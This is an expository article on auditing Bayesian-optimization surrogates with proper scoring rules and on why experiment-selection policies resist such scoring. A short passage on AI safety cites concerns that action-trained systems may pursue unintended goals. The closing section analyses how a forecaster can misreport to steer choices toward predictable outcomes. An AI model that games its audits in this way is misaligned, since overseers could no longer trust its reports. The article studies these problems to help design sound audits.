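# Proper Scoring Rules as an Audit of Predictors and of Experiment-Selection Policies

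## What do a predictor and an experiment-selection policy each do?

A program that plans scientific experiments usually has two parts. A predictor gives a probability distribution for the outcome of each experiment not yet run, and a selection policy uses the data gathered so far to choose the next experiment. Laboratories use such programs when every trial takes time or money, for instance to grow thin films, develop catalysts or find the reaction conditions that give the most product. Anyone evaluating such a program has to examine both parts. The predictor at first seems easier to examine, because a measurement can show that a prediction was poor, but no instrument measures whether an experiment was the right one to run.

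The best-known method for combining a predictor with an experiment-selection policy is Bayesian optimization. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces it to work by Kushner in 1964 and by Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1970s, and credits a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues with making it popular. It suits problems where at most a few hundred trials are possible and no known formula connects an experiment's settings to its result. The predictor is called a surrogate because it stands in for experiments that have not been run. The selection policy usually uses an acquisition function, a formula or network that assigns each candidate experiment a number, and picks the candidate with the highest number.

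### One round at the bench

A chemist who wants the highest possible yield from a reaction (the amount of product as a fraction of the most the reaction could give) can vary the solvent, ligand, catalyst loading and temperature. Even a handful of options for each gives thousands of combinations. Chemists commonly change one variable at a time, which is slow when there are many variables and misses interactions between them. In 2021 the Doyle group released an open-source alternative, a Bayesian optimization package called EDBO, which they tuned on real reaction data from the chemical literature. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) reports that EDBO performed best with the same surrogate and essentially the same acquisition function as in the example below.

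Choosing experiments well can save a lot of work. Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) worked with four starting materials and two reaction routes in *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*. They reached a conversion above 80% for all four materials in 23 experiments, which covered about 0.2% of the possible combinations.

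*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) gives the steps of the method in this order for laboratory work. The chemist begins with a few reactions she has already run, chosen at random or by experience. She fits the surrogate to their yields. The program then computes the acquisition function for every candidate and reports the one with the highest value. She runs that reaction, measures the yield, adds the result to the data and fits the surrogate again. She continues in this way until the yield stops improving or reaches her target, or until her budget runs out.

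The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each candidate, it returns a mean, which is the expected yield, and a standard deviation, which indicates how far the true yield may lie from that mean. Together they describe a normal distribution, or bell curve. The model is based on the assumption that similar conditions give similar yields, so the standard deviation is small near reactions the chemist has already run and large in regions she has never tried.

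Suppose her best yield so far is 0.75 and she is choosing between the two candidates that stand out. Candidate A uses a ligand unlike any she has tested. The surrogate gives it a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which puts 95% probability on a yield between about 0.50 and 0.90. Candidate B is a slight variation on her best reaction. Its mean is 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts 95% probability on a yield between about 0.70 and 0.78. Both means are below her best yield.

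### Expected improvement

The most common answer comes from an acquisition function called expected improvement, which Frazier derives from a thought experiment. Imagine that the chemist can run one more reaction, and must then settle for the best conditions she has actually tested. If the new yield exceeds 0.75, she gains the difference. If it falls short she gains nothing, but she loses nothing either, since she can go back to her old conditions. The improvement is thus the new yield minus 0.75, or zero if that is negative. She cannot know it in advance, but she can average it over the distribution that the surrogate gives. For a normal distribution the average has an exact formula, here in the form used by Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*:

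EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) · Φ(Z) + σ(x) · φ(Z), with Z = (μ(x) − f⁺) / σ(x)

μ(x) and σ(x) are the surrogate's mean and standard deviation for candidate x, and f⁺ is the best result so far. Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z, and φ(Z) is the height of the standard normal curve at Z. The expected improvement is set to zero where σ(x) is zero.

For candidate A, Z is (0.70 − 0.75) / 0.10 = −0.5. With Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309 and φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.352, the expected improvement is −0.05 × 0.309 + 0.10 × 0.352, or about 0.020. For candidate B, Z is (0.74 − 0.75) / 0.02, which is also −0.5, and the expected improvement is −0.01 × 0.309 + 0.02 × 0.352, or about 0.004.

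| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.75 | Average gain if it does | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.02 | 31% | 0.013 | 0.004 |

So the chemist runs A, although B has the higher mean. The two candidates are equally likely to beat her record, so A's advantage comes entirely from the size of the possible gain. B is unlikely to beat the record by more than a few hundredths, while A might beat it by a tenth or more. The formula doesn't penalize A for the equally real possibility that it turns out badly. B's mean would have to rise to about 0.77, above the current record, for its expected improvement to match A's.

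If A then yields 0.81, the record rises, B's mean is now three and a half standard deviations below it, and B's expected improvement falls almost to zero unless the new result also changes the forecast for B. If A yields 0.66, the record stays the same, but the surrogate's forecasts for reactions similar to A become lower and narrower. Both results change the ranking used in the next round.

Expected improvement is the best possible rule only under the thought experiment's conditions, where one trial is left and the surrogate's probabilities are right. With more trials to come, as Frazier points out, it is no longer obviously optimal, because the chemist may still learn where to look later from a reaction with little chance of a high yield. In principle she could compute the best plan for the whole series, but in practice this is extremely hard because the calculation grows so fast with the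 number of trials. Researchers have therefore devised other acquisition functions. One, entropy search, ranks experiments by how much they should reduce the uncertainty about where the best conditions lie.

### Where prediction ends and choice begins

In this example, the surrogate and the policy can be changed separately. If the chemist keeps the surrogate but replaces expected improvement with a simpler policy, "run the candidate with the highest mean", the predictions stay the same but the chemist runs B instead of A. Changing the surrogate while keeping expected improvement can also affect the choice. If the surrogate gives A a standard deviation of 0.05 rather than 0.10, A's expected improvement drops to about 0.004, level with B's, and a small further reduction would switch the choice to B.

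An assumption made before the first experiment can change where the search goes. In regions without data, a Gaussian process usually predicts a baseline value set in advance. Wakabayashi and Otsuka show that two surrogates fitted to the same results, but with different baselines, agree near the tested conditions and disagree far from them. A high baseline makes unexplored regions look promising, so the search moves into them, while a low one keeps the search near conditions already tested. They describe a project on growing thin films of strontium titanate. To keep the search from getting stuck, the project drew a new baseline at random in each round, from the range between the worst and best results so far. It obtained high-quality films after 44 growth runs.

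The acquisition function adds to the surrogate a judgment of which outcomes are worth having. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (Perrone, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Amazon's cloud service that uses the same loop to tune machine-learning models, describes the acquisition function as a utility function averaged over the surrogate's predictions. A utility function is a rule that says how good each outcome would be, and the surrogate doesn't need one. A chemist who wanted to suppress the reaction instead of promoting it could keep the same surrogate and change only the rule for choosing experiments.

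A selection policy can be a person rather than a formula. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, define it as a map from the accumulated data to the design of the next experiment. In a case study in *CIME4R*, a paper about software for exploring reaction-optimization campaigns, chemists stopped an EDBO run after its fourth round and chose the next five experiments themselves. They used the predicted yields, standard deviations and acquisition values, along with their own knowledge. Three ligands had very uncertain predictions because nobody had tried them in that part of the search, and every chemist decided to test at least one of them.

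Researchers commonly compare policies by their regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the best result the policy reached. If the best conditions in the chemist's space would give 0.92 and the best she finds give 0.81, her regret is 0.11. A variant adds up the gaps after each round, which also penalizes slow progress. Computing regret requires knowing the best achievable result, which a chemist in the middle of a real search does not know. Foldager and colleagues could compute regret exactly on artificial test functions, where the optimum is known, but on a real tuning problem they had to estimate it from the values they had observed.

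The surrogate and the selection policy can each be learned. A surrogate learns from measured outcomes, as the Gaussian process does each time the chemist enters a new yield. A selection policy can learn from rewards based on the results of the experiments it chooses. In *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization*, Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues (2019) kept the Gaussian process but replaced the acquisition formula with a neural network, which they trained by trial and error with low regret as the reward.

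### Why the division matters for safety

This difference in training matters to some AI safety researchers because they worry that systems trained on the results of their actions may come to pursue goals nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scientific AI that explains and predicts instead of acting. A later paper from the same group, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires that training never reward the predictor for the effects of its deployed answers. But science also needs experiments, and choosing one is a form of acting, because running it uses up materials, changes something in the world and determines which data the predictor will see next. The tutorial by Yu and colleagues covers experiment selection under the heading "Acting and Decision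 Making". The 2025 proposal includes a component that suggests informative experiments for humans to run, so a system meant only to predict may still need a policy for choosing them.

Whether outsiders can check such a system then depends on the claim that people can check predictions against outcomes but have no comparable outcome for choices. The chemist could keep twenty measured yields out of the surrogate's training data and compare each with its forecast using a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the distribution it believes. If A yields 0.66, she can use that result to assess the forecast for A, but not to tell whether A was the right reaction to run. She can judge her policy only by its results, such as the best yield from a whole series of choices.

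A good score on twenty held-out reactions is reassuring about the next reaction only if the next one resembles those twenty, and a policy that favors uncertain candidates will often pick one that doesn't. The claim about choices may also be too strong. Anyone with the surrogate and the data can recompute expected improvement, so an outsider could at least check, before the chemist runs anything, whether the program proposed the candidate that its own rule ranks highest.

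## How does a proper scoring rule check predictions?

A surrogate's forecast for a reaction is a distribution, but the measurement is a single number. If the surrogate predicts a yield of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the reaction gives 62%, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the measurement into one number, which an auditor can average over many reactions. Under some rules, a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting a distribution she doesn't believe.

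Suppose the chemist thinks a reaction has a 70% chance of working, and someone pays her, in dollars, the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she reports 70%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 cents. If she claims to be certain it will work, she can expect 70 cents. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this payment the linear score and show that it encourages the same exaggeration for continuous quantities such as yields. Their paper, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2007, is a standard reference on rules that avoid this problem.

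Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first proper scoring rule, in 1950. Brier's penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the chemist believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. No other report brings her expected penalty below 0.21.

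### The definition, and a proof for log loss

Write S(P, y) for the penalty on forecast P when the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Q can stand for the true distribution or for what the forecaster believes. On the second reading, the inequality says that she expects the lowest penalty from an honest report. Gneiting and Raftery work with rewards instead of penalties, so their inequality points the other way.

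Log loss is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or for a continuous quantity the density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. The proof that it is strictly proper takes a few lines. If outcomes follow q and the forecaster reports p, her expected loss exceeds that of the honest report by

E_Q[−ln p(Y)] − E_Q[−ln q(Y)] = E_Q[ln(q(Y)/p(Y))] = KL(Q‖P)

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Putting t = p(Y)/q(Y) gives

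KL(Q‖P) ≥ 1 − E_Q[p(Y)/q(Y)] ≥ 0

The last step holds because E_Q[p(Y)/q(Y)] is the sum of p over the outcomes that are possible under q, which is at most 1. Both inequalities become equalities only when p and q agree. A wrong report therefore raises the expected log loss by exactly its divergence from the truth. If the chemist says 90% when the true probability is 70%, her expected log loss rises from 0.611 to 0.765. If she says 100%, it becomes infinite, because the event she ruled out happens 30% of the time.

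The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, starts from the cumulative distribution F(x), the forecast probability that the yield is at most x. A perfect forecast would be a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the measured value y. CRPS is the squared distance between the two curves:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x, and 0 otherwise. The integral amounts to asking "will the yield be at most x?" for every threshold x and adding up Brier's penalties. If the true curve is G, the expected extra cost of reporting F is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is zero only when the curves coincide, so CRPS is strictly proper too (for distributions with a finite mean). For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form:

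CRPS = σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ) / σ

Φ and φ mean the same as in the formula for expected improvement. CRPS has the same unit as the yield, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error.

### Two surrogates and one measured yield

For the reaction that gave 62%, both surrogates had predicted 60%, the wide one with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the narrow one with a standard deviation of 1.

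For a normal forecast, log loss is ln(σ√(2π)) + z²/2, where σ is the forecast's standard deviation and z is the size of the miss in standard deviations. The first term grows with σ and the second with z. The wide surrogate missed by 0.4 standard deviations, so its loss is 2.53 + 0.08 = 2.61. The narrow one missed by 2, so its loss is 0.92 + 2.00 = 2.92.

| Surrogate | Mean | Standard deviation | Log loss | CRPS |
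|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 60 | 5 | 2.61 | 1.483 |
| Narrow | 60 | 1 | 2.92 | 1.453 |

The wide surrogate wins on log loss, and the narrow one wins by a hair on CRPS. One reaction proves little, but more data need not remove the disagreement. Suppose yields under these conditions really scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 2, so that both surrogates are wrong about the spread. Over endless repeats, the average scores would approach these values:

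| Forecast | Standard deviation | Expected log loss | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2.11 | 1.128 |
| Wide | 5 | 2.61 | 1.476 |
| Narrow | 1 | 2.92 | 1.220 |

Both rules rank the correct forecast first, as any strictly proper rule must, but they rank the two wrong ones in opposite orders. This reversal occurs for any true standard deviation between about 1.83 and 2.65. Properness guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the correct one. How much worse a wrong forecast scores depends on how the rule measures its distance from the correct one, and these two rules measure it differently. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they consider this unavoidable.

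Log loss and CRPS differ more when a forecast misses badly. If the reaction had given 70%, the narrow surrogate would have missed by ten of its own standard deviations. Its log loss would be 50.9, compared with 4.5 for the wide surrogate, while its CRPS would be 9.4, compared with 7.3. In a test of twenty reactions, that one miss would add about 2.5 to the narrow surrogate's average log loss.

### What the choice of rule decides

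Log loss penalizes false confidence very heavily, and CRPS penalizes it much less. A developer who knows that a surrogate is overconfident therefore has a reason to prefer CRPS, so the auditor should choose the rule before seeing any scores.

There are reasonable arguments for both log loss and CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo's 1979 view that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. That view leads to log loss, essentially the only proper rule that depends on just the density at the outcome. Atmospheric scientists have argued that a forecast deserves some credit for putting probability near the outcome. If the yield is 62, a forecast concentrated at 61 is more useful than one concentrated at 30, even if both give 62 the same tiny density. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025)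 adds that fitting with CRPS is often more robust than fitting with log loss when no model in the family being fitted is correct.

*ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, reports scores under seven proper rules because it isn't tied to any one application. This helps readers see where a model is weak. In an audit, though, a developer could cite whichever rule ranks their model most favorably, unless one rule has priority from the start.

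No scoring rule is enough to check predictions of rare extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel report a theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any distribution there is another with a different tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the first. A surrogate could therefore badly misjudge the chance of a runaway reaction with almost no loss in expected score. Some rules put extra weight on high-impact outcomes, but someone worried about a particular accident would still need other evidence about it.

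People also read too much into log loss, since a model can have a better log loss and still make worse point predictions. Machine-learning papers often report log loss with the sign reversed, as test log-likelihood, where higher is better. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted two Gaussian processes to points scattered around a sine curve. The first recovered the curve well, with a typical error of 0.355, but its noise level had been fixed far too high. The second missed the curve and fell back on its baseline value, with a typical error of 0.737, yet it had the better log-likelihood. In a second example, which used straight-line models and 395,000 test points, the model with the better log-likelihood again made worse point predictions, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

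In another example, they asked whether an input had any effect on an output, using a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact Bayesian analysis put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, so the input clearly had an effect. Of the several approximations they compared, the one with the best test log-likelihood gave a range from −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero and so leaves open whether the input had any effect. It scored better because its extra uncertainty about the slope happened to compensate for the noise that the model had left out. A good held-out score is evidence about a surrogate's predictions, but the surrogate may still give a poor account of what causes the yield.

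A forecaster can also exploit rounded data to lower the log loss. If the laboratory records yields to the nearest whole percent, the forecaster can concentrate the probability for each percentage point in a spike one hundredth as wide, centered on the whole number. The density at every possible measurement then rises a hundredfold and the log loss falls by 4.6, although the forecaster knows no more about the chemistry. Gneiting and Raftery mention that this problem occurred in a forecasting competition in 2005. The auditor can avoid it by scoring the probability given to each whole number or by using CRPS.

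### What a score is made of

Waghmare and Ziegel give a standard way of splitting an expected score into parts:

score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Brier's penalty is easy to calculate. Suppose a surrogate forecasts whether each of 100 reactions will work. It gives 50 of them a 90% chance, and 40 of those work. It gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 10 of those work. Overall, half the reactions work.

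Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, which is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 in both groups. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, and it measures how far the surrogate separates reactions that tend to work from those that don't. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of success times that of failure, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no forecaster can change it. The score is miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

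A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated on this set but scores 0.25, because the forecasts don't separate the events that happen from those that don't. Calibration alone is therefore a weak sign of knowledge. Resolution, the ability to separate them, takes information. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proves that extra information never worsens the expected score of a forecaster who uses it correctly. The expected score improves whenever the information changes the forecast.

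Correcting the surrogate's figures to 80% and 20% would improve its score to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 may come from real randomness in the reactions or from information the surrogate lacks, such as the solvent's moisture content, but the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

Because every score includes uncertainty, no fixed score can serve as a pass mark. If 95 of the 100 reactions had failed, a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0475 with no knowledge of chemistry, far better than the surrogate's 0.17 on the harder set. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Log loss for a continuous quantity also depends on the unit. If the laboratory writes yields as fractions instead of percentages, the wide surrogate's loss changes from 2.61 to −2.00. The narrow surrogate's loss falls by the same amount, so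 the difference between them is unchanged.

Meteorologists often rescale scores so that a chosen baseline gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. With a constant 50% forecast as the baseline, the surrogate gets 0.32. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. For Brier's rule, the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows, but subtracting the baseline's score without rescaling avoids the problem.

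### An audit, step by step

The auditor makes most of the decisions before anyone sees a test result, starting with the scoring rule and the method of combining scores. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) compares two common methods of combining scores, averaging rescaled scores and averaging each model's rank across data sets, and finds that they sometimes lead to conflicting conclusions.

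Then he fixes the test set. In the chemist's laboratory, this might be twenty reactions drawn at random from the range of conditions the audit is meant to cover. Their yields are withheld before anyone trains or tunes the surrogate. (Reactions chosen by a selection policy raise a separate problem.) The people involved shouldn't know the outcomes either. In *Short-term Forecasting of the Prevalence of Trachoma*, a study of an eye disease, the organizers kept a modeler, a statistician and 15 experts from seeing the final results or each other's forecasts.

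He also needs a baseline. A natural minimum is a forecast that gives every test reaction the same distribution, whatever its conditions, based on the spread of yields in the training data. A simple existing model is a harder baseline to beat. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) scores methods of predicting AI models' capabilities by taking the logarithm of the density that a method gave to the measured capability and subtracting the same quantity for a baseline. Two methods with similar squared errors can get different scores, because the density also depends on how much uncertainty was in each method's prediction.

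The auditor receives the surrogate's twenty forecasts only after that. He then looks at the yields, subtracts the surrogate's loss from the baseline's on each reaction, and reports the average difference with an interval. Deshpande and colleagues give the usual approximation for an average score's interval, which is the average plus or minus 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across test cases and n is their number. It works equally well for differences. Suppose the surrogate beats the baseline by 0.30 on average, with s = 0.80. With twenty reactions, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66, so the surrogate may be no better than the baseline. With eighty reactions and the same average and s, the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.48.

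That formula assumes that the test cases are independent, and reactions that share a ligand or a bad batch of solvent are not. One remedy is to compare scores group by group. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) does this for hard drives, grouping by year. It fits each model to the data up to the end of one year, scores the model's forecasts of the next year's failures by log score, and calculates the standard error from how much the difference between models' scores varies from year to year. The chemist could group reactions by ligand, though twenty reactions would give very few groups.

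When an audit compares several surrogates, the auditor should also allow for the chance that one scores best by luck. The trachoma study corrected its pairwise comparisons for this. It also recalculated how well each forecast fitted the results after making the forecast slightly more or less certain, a check that would suit most audits. If slightly less certainty improves the fit, the forecaster was overconfident.

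### Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass?

A forecaster who wants to pass the audit is harder to check than a fitted surrogate, which has no such motive. Since the 1990s, economists and statisticians have studied whether a test can expose such a forecaster who knows nothing about what they are predicting.

*On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) traces the question to Dawid's calibration test, which checks, for instance, whether it rained on about 40% of the days for which the forecast was 40%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities never fails this test. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that someone with no knowledge of the weather can also pass it, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. This forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and so can keep adjusting to make up for earlier errors in calibration.

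In 2003, Sandroni extended the result far beyond calibration. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, state the conditions precisely. The test must pass or fail the forecaster after a finite number of periods. It must be "prequential", meaning that it uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that actually occurred. A forecaster who knows the process generating the data must pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever process in some allowed class that is. If the class is also compact and convex, meaning that any mixture of allowed processes is allowed, then an ignorant forecaster can choose a theory at random in such a way that she passes with probability nearly 1 − ε or higher, whatever process generates the data.

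The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who picks a theory, and an opponent, who picks the process. If the opponent draws the process at random from any distribution, the resulting mixture is itself an allowed process, so a forecaster who knew the distribution could report the mixture and pass with probability 1 − ε. A minimax theorem then implies that the forecaster can draw her theory from a single distribution and pass with almost that probability, whichever process the opponent picks. The proof shows that this distribution exists but doesn't construct it.

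Suppose a test passes any forecaster whose Brier penalty is at or below a fixed mark. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, even a forecaster who knows this scores 0.25, so the mark can't be lower than 0.25 if she is to pass. But someone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25 no matter what happens. A fixed mark that lets the best possible forecaster pass when outcomes are this noisy therefore also passes someone who knows nothing, however predictable the outcomes are.

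Sandroni and Shmaya cite a 2008 result by Shmaya that ignorant forecasters can pass even infinitely long prequential tests if every possible process is allowed. Finite prequential tests still fail to screen them out when the allowed processes are restricted to those in which the order of outcomes carries no information, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Sandroni and Shmaya combine this restriction with infinite data to construct a prequential test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

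Dropping the prequential condition also changes the answer. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that rejects the truth with probability zero and that a strategic forecaster can't manipulate. The test requires the forecaster's whole theory, including what she would have predicted after events that never took place. That is an unreasonable demand to make of a human expert, but a surrogate is a program, so an auditor with access to it can feed it invented results and record what it predicts next, though only for as many invented histories as time allows.

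The audit described above is also harder to bluff than Foster and Vohra's setting. The surrogate submits all twenty forecasts before anyone sees a yield, so it can't use early results to correct its record. If the auditor can also assume that the test outcomes are independent of one another, the class of allowed processes is no longer convex. For example, a coin heavily biased in an unknown direction is a mixture of two independent processes, but its tosses are not independent, because each gives information about the next. The proof then breaks down, but this added protection depends on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful for reactions from the same batch.

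*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that compares two forecasters by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the whole sequence of outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. If only one of them knows the true process, then either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were close to the informed one's. A related test by Feinberg and Stewart, for infinite sequences of forecasts, checks each forecaster's calibration against the forecasts of the others. A forecaster who knows the process passes it with probability 1, whatever strategies the others use.

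The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between two forecasters' total log losses, so a held-out audit that uses log loss and includes a rival forecaster already computes it. The guarantee depends on one of the two forecasters being informed. If the surrogate's only rival is an uninformed baseline, a win shows that the surrogate predicted these reactions better than the baseline did, but not how much better an informed forecaster would have done.

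## Why can the choice of an experiment not be scored like a prediction?

In the audit of twenty held-out reactions, the auditor scored the surrogate's forecast for each reaction against the measured yield. To score a selection policy the same way, the auditor would need a correct answer to compare each choice with. There isn't one, because nobody sees what the rejected experiments would have given, the value of an experiment depends on what the chemist does afterwards, and "best" is undefined until someone says what the experiments are for.

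### The results nobody measured

If the chemist runs A and gets a yield of 0.66, she can't tell whether B would have been the better choice without knowing B's yield. She could run B too, but she would then have the same problem with every other candidate. Once she had run them all, she would know which was best and would no longer need a selection policy.

Some decisions can be scored like predictions. Boutilier (2011) gives an example in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, where a mayor must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a rented banquet hall. Wherever she holds it, she finds out whether it rained, so anyone can work out afterwards how the other choice would have gone. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that any decision problem of this kind is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. The forecaster reports a probability of rain, the rule selects the best decision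 for that probability, and the score is the value of that decision in the actual weather.

The chemist's choice, by contrast, determines which yield she measures. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) concludes from this that no strictly proper scoring rule can evaluate forecasts about the actions not selected. A laboratory can avoid this problem only in retrospective tests, where every candidate's yield is already on record and is revealed on request.

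### What comes after the first experiment

Laboratories often run experiments to rule out explanations, with no yield to raise. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that held competing hypotheses about yeast genes and chose experiments to discriminate among them. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024), which deals with a similar problem, writes the lowest expected cost of finding the true hypothesis as a recurrence:

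EC(H, T) = min over t in T of [C_t + p(t) · EC(H_t, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) · EC(H′_t, T − t)]

H is the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, and T is the set of experiments still available. C_t is the cost of experiment t, and p(t) is the probability that its result is positive. H_t and H′_t are the hypotheses that remain after a positive and a negative result, respectively. EC is zero when at most one hypothesis remains. EC appears on both sides of the expression, so the value of the next experiment depends on the best way to continue after each of its results.

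Suppose a reaction that has always worked stops working. The chemist is sure that exactly one thing is wrong. She assigns a probability of 50% to wet solvent, 25% to a dead catalyst, and 25% to an impure starting material. She can test each explanation by replacing the suspect ingredient, which takes three hours for the solvent and two for either of the others.

If she tests the solvent first, she spends three hours and has a 50% chance of needing a second test, which takes two hours, to separate the remaining explanations. The expected total is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 hours. If she tests the catalyst first, she spends two hours and has a 75% chance of needing a second test, for which she can use the two-hour test of the starting material. The expected total is then 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 hours, so she should start with the catalyst.

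Now suppose she has no fresh starting material, so she can't run that test. Starting with the solvent still takes 4 hours on average. Starting with the catalyst now takes an average of 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25 hours, because the follow-up must be the three-hour solvent test. The catalyst test still takes two hours and is just as likely to be positive, but it is no longer the right first choice.

EC cannot be measured, because it is an average over many possible sequences of results, only one of which will happen, and it depends on the chemist's own probabilities. It is also hard to compute when there are many hypotheses and experiments. The 2024 paper's system roughly estimates the cost of everything after the next experiment by multiplying the average cost of the remaining experiments by the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the original example, with the probabilities rescaled after each result,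 this gives 4 hours for the solvent and about 3.7 for the catalyst. The ranking is correct, but the catalyst figure is slightly off.

The minimum in the formula also assumes that she continues optimally. A policy can choose a good first experiment and waste it with poor later ones, and we can't tell from the total hours alone which choice was bad.

### Best for what purpose?

In the earlier example of expected improvement, candidate A (mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.10) was a better choice than B (mean 0.74, standard deviation 0.02) for beating a record of 0.75. If the chemist instead needs a yield of at least 0.70 for a batch due tomorrow, B gives her a 98% chance and A only 50%. The surrogate's forecasts are the same in both cases, and a given measured yield would give them the same score.

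Strictly proper scoring rules can differ too, but only in how they rank mistaken forecasts. Two people with different purposes can disagree about which experiment should rank first even if both know every probability exactly. King makes the related point that an AI system can estimate how much answering a research question would reduce scientific uncertainty, but it can't decide on its own which human needs should have priority.

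People can agree on the purpose in advance. They can also agree to judge one step at a time, for instance by how much the next yield exceeds the record, which takes a single measurement. But the results of the experiments that were not chosen are still missing, and this can make a false forecast score better than a true one.

### When the forecast decides what the chemist runs

The chemist has two new reactions, again called A and B, that either work or fail. A works with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. She doesn't know these probabilities, so she asks a paid forecaster who does. She then runs whichever reaction he reports as likelier to work and charges him Brier's penalty, the squared error of his forecast for that reaction. She can't score his other forecast because she never runs that reaction.

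| Report for A | Report for B | Reaction she runs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.09 |

If he tells the truth, she runs A and he expects to lose 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If he claims that A has only a 5% chance, she runs B, and he expects to lose 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 with an honest forecast for B. She never runs A, so his claim about it is not tested. If he did this a hundred times with similar pairs, about ten of the hundred reactions she ran would succeed, and he would be perfectly calibrated because he had rated each of them at 10%.

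The definition of a proper score, which squared error meets, compares reports while holding the distribution of outcomes fixed. Here the report decides which distribution produces the outcome, so there is no contradiction. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes the "label", the outcome used for scoring, as a function of the report when the principal (the person taking the advice) always follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's outcome.

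The forecaster gains by steering the chemist toward reactions with predictable outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case, with rewards instead of penalties. The best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under Brier's rule, an honest forecast earns 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the forecaster recommends the bad one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the same incentive under log scoring. This bias is particularly bad for a laboratory, because chemists learn nothing from an experiment whose outcome they already know.

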